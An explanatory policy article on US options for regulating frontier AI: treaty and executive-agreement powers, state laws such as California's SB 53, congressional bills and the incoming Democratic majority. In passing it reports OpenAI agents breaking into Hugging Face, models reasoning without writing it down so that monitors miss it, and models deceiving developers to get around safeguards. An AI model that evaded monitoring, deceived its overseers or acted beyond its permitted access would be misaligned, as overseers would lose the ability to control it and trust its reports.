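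However, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the finding but says the AI systems used as monitors will improve too. Evidence from four models from one company can't settle this, and neither company is neutral about a rule that would limit it.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add other measures: a capability index that includes the later training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also calls for more attention to how much model development AI does. These measures are closer to what people fear, but harder to turn into one legal limit. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,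 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Inspectors would need access to unreleased models for any of these tests. In late November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Evaluators inside the company could confirm this simple promise from its computer records, but people outside can only trust the company. For an agreement with China, evaluators would need the same access in Beijing and Hangzhou as in San Francisco, and each government would have to trust their reports.

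## What can Congress and the president do?

The president decides whether the United States negotiates over AI, while Congress writes most of the rules that American companies must follow. Trump and Xi could agree on a testing standard at their next meeting, but OpenAI might still have no legal duty to meet it. Fitzpatrick asked Congress to work towards a global solution, but its strongest powers are over American companies.

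### Who can commit the country

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present approve it, which means 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats from January, according to a 19 November letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat. A treaty with China would then need at least 11 Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Thirteen Republicans voted for the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010, so this is possible. But in 2012 a treaty on the rights of disabled people, modelled partly on American law, fell five votes short.

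Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. They can make an executive agreement alone if it relies on powers they already have. Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it does with trade deals and did with the 1972 limits on American and Soviet missiles. A 1961 arms control law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States accepts a militarily significant limit on its forces or weapons. That requirement might not apply to a cap on training compute for private labs, but it probably would if the cap also covered the Pentagon.

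A president can easily drop an agreement that a predecessor made alone. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. If Trump signed an executive agreement on AI, China could count on it only until his term ends in January 2029.

A treaty is more durable, but presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress. George W. Bush took the United States out of a missile defence treaty in 2002, and Trump left one on medium-range missiles in 2019. Congress can try to make leaving harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law, but no court has ruled on whether Congress has the power to do this.

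The United States usually needs a domestic law to carry out an international promise about private companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president acting alone cannot give a treaty obligation the force of domestic law when neither the treaty nor Congress has done so. Sometimes the president can use an existing statute. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies, to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump could do the same. The government could also refuse to buy AI from companies that do not report incidents.

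### What Congress can do without a treaty

Congress has five main ways to act on its own:

- **Set standards for American companies.** It could require tests before release, monitoring of AI agents during training, or outside audits.
- **Pay for testing.** The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million in 2024, a tiny sum compared with the cost of training one frontier model.
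- **Write export controls.** A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department restrict sales of sensitive technology, and Congress can add or remove restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, which might later help inspectors check a treaty.
- **Require reports.** These can come from companies or from the government. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the text of new international agreements, including nonbinding ones likely to affect foreign policy significantly.
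- **Direct or restrict negotiations.** Congress cannot make a president negotiate, but it can set goals and promise a quick vote on the result, as it has for trade talks.

Congress can also use its control of spending to stop cooperation. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. In September, Fitzpatrick and his colleagues requested, among other things, that the Commerce Department's AI testers compare methods with Chinese testers. A restriction like NASA's would prevent that.

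### Why the administration resists new rules

The Trump administration has opposed most AI regulation and spent more effort on removing state rules than on writing federal ones. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and told officials to remove policies that held back American "dominance". That May, House Republicans included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in Trump's tax bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1.

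Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out at the time. To block one, the government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. That got harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

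In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for an AI law. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, and recommended leaving regulation to existing agencies that know their industries. States would keep some powers, including enforcing general laws that protect children and deciding where companies can build data centres.

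Some of the administration's arguments are reasonable. A small company can't easily follow fifty different laws, and California's voters should not set policy for Texas. Existing laws on fraud, product safety and hacking already cover many harms from AI. An early rule can also become outdated quickly, as the 10^26 threshold may already have done. But these arguments support one national standard, and the administration's proposals offered little to replace the state rules on frontier models.

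Trump's own argument is mostly about growth and competition. On 14 September 2026, the day PBS News reported his rejection of greater oversight, he wrote on Truth Social that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". In the post, which is linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil. He complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get, and claimed that Xi would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

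Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He took this as a reason to distrust the companies' warnings. Fitzpatrick made nearly the same observation in November but concluded that the companies must know guardrails are needed.

### From "hoax" to self-policing

Two weeks after the post, Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI executives at the White House. He called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). In practice, that means nobody can enforce it in court. Unlike a constitution, the accord is not law, although CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes the phrase "almost like a constitution" in its headline.

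The accord includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as Rugaber and colleagues reported. But Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The executive order in that headline replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but the change in terminology does not give companies any new duties.

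In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force may be the committee that Trump had said would watch over the accord. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House now treats advanced AI partly as a security problem, as Fitzpatrick does.

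Trump's tone has changed more than his policy. By late November he was speaking of "minimum guardrails" with China, but he had not proposed a binding rule for American companies. Three days after the midterm elections, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

### The states' rules

For now, three state laws come closest to a set of American rules for frontier developers.

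California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The news site The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.

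Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Trump's accord also includes outside audits, but it is not legally binding.

These laws are milder than critics sometimes suggest. None requires a licence to train a model, and a fine of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. California's definition of a critical safety incident also has a large gap. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. If no one is, a developer generally has to report only when a model deceives it to get around safeguards, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known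 AI accident so far, did not meet this definition and so did not have to be reported.

The effect of preemption on these laws depends on whether Congress makes the federal rule a floor or a ceiling. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline, while a ceiling would give companies the full 15 days in every state. The worst case for safety is that Congress blocks state rules without setting a federal one, which is close to what the House passed in 2025.

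Even a temporary ban could do lasting damage. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) published a draft that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such a ban took effect in January 2027 and covered the Illinois law, the first audits under that law would slip from 2028 to 2030 at the earliest. OpenAI's timetable calls for an automated AI researcher by then.

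### Is Fitzpatrick unusual in his party?

More Republicans share Fitzpatrick's support for AI rules than his support for international ones. Ten days before his interview, a group of House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first congressional caucus focused on AI safety. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls this notable because the White House opposes regulation so firmly. The three co-chairs, who are not in that count, include one more Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The caucus therefore has eight Republicans among its 29 members, and those eight are less than 4% of the party's House members.

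*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026) does not list Fitzpatrick among the caucus's members. He had already lost his seat, so his absence may mean only that he was leaving Congress. The caucus plans to support bipartisan safety bills, arrange briefings soon after AI incidents and raise public awareness. None of its five announced goals mentions China or an international agreement.

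The Republican members do not all want the same thing either. Obernolte joined the caucus but has also worked to block state laws. Three of the seven Republican founding members represent Utah, where the White House opposed a Republican state legislator's AI transparency bill in February 2026. Fitzpatrick's record is mixed, since he voted for the House version of the tax bill that contained the ten-year ban, though his vote on a package of about a thousand pages is weak evidence of his view of one clause.

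Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent Republican supporter of mandatory testing in the Senate. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Senate leaders in September that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate committee that handles most technology bills, has led the push for preemption. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He also signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

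Republican voters seem closer to Fitzpatrick than to Trump on AI rules. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The same year, Gallup found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. Both polls predate the July break-in, and neither included a question about an agreement with China. People also tend to support rules in general more readily than a specific rule with clear drawbacks.

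A Reuters poll published in October 2026 also found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The new caucus cited polling in which 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI. Concern this evenly spread gives Republicans some freedom to disagree with Trump, but those who agree with him do not lose support for it, because few voters have an obvious alternative.

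### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Four proposals matter most for frontier models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Creates a federal programme to test and monitor advanced AI |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Sets a broad federal framework for AI |
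| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Moran | Requires a way for people to shut a system down |
| Senate draft | Senate negotiators | Lets the government block unsafe models |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the toughest of those with named sponsors. Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the Department of Energy the information it needed for testing. A company that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company could still afford that if the product earned more than the fine, although the total owed would grow each day.

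Requiring a kill switch would solve only part of the problem. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time if it had known what they were doing. The requirement would work best with monitoring, so that someone would know when to use the switch.

The Frontier Act's sponsors had proposed in their June draft to write existing federal AI programmes into law and block state laws, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (Roll Call, 2026) describes how the proposal also exposed a split between Democrats willing to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation.

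The Senate draft goes furthest. It would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. It would also let the government stop the release of an unsafe model, a power similar to the one Amodei wanted for a federal agency. The draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

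Two days after that report, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter about what any federal framework should contain. Its signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The letter, which ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published, has three main demands:

1. The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
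2. Independent audits of advanced models should be mandatory, and should cover models that companies use only internally.
3. A federal law should be a floor that leaves states free to go further.

The Senate draft's power to block models could help meet the first demand, but overriding state laws conflicts with the third. That conflict is likely to decide whether a bill passes. Preemption is what the industry and the White House most want from Congress, so Democrats would lose their best leverage by conceding it for nothing, but may get no deal if they refuse it altogether. Congress could compromise by overriding state law only where an equally strong federal duty is already in force. New York's deadline would then lapse when a federal 72-hour deadline took effect, rather than years earlier.

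On the same day as the coalition's letter, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan group urging House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026). But by the election Congress had passed no law restricting AI development. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

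### Democratic control from January

Winning both houses gives Democrats control of the agenda but not enough votes to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a minority's power to block a vote by extending debate. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans. It is easy to imagine four joining them on AI, given the support that Hawley's bill and the House caucus have attracted. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need eleven Republican senators to break openly with Trump.

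They have one encouraging precedent. In January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, the only override of his first term. He had objected partly because the bill did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what users post. Many Republicans voted against him anyway because they didn't want to hold up military pay and programmes.

Democrats could use the same method for AI by adding rules to a bill that has to pass every year, as Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, suggested to Reuters. Mills thinks the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate" and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Supporters of preemption also tried this method in late 2025, but failed to get preemption into the defence bill. From January, Democratic leaders will be able to keep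 it out of the bills they bring to a vote.

Democrats have different priorities for AI legislation. According to Claims Journal, Trahan plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and another clarifying when companies are liable for what their AI systems do. Schumer says his priority is protecting consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, which voters can see on their bills. Congress could easily spend 2027 on those costs and leave frontier models for later.

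John Hickenlooper's letter to Schumer and Van Hollen during the race for majority leader was partly an attempt to prevent that. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper listed "day-one" policies, including support for outside evaluators, measures against cyber and biological threats, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted senators to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reported that he would stay in the race with China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are regulated.

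A ban on recursive self-improvement would stop American companies from using what may become the fastest way to improve their AI, so it would test how far Democrats are willing to restrict AI if China doesn't. As with a speed limit, Congress could make the ban depend on similar limits in China.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Oversight is the most certain of these because it needs neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways their designers did not intend. The companies could ignore a request from the minority party, but in January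 Democrats will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, already wants AI executives to testify under oath.

Committees could question the administration as well, and press Bessent for the details of the alert channel that neither government has made public.
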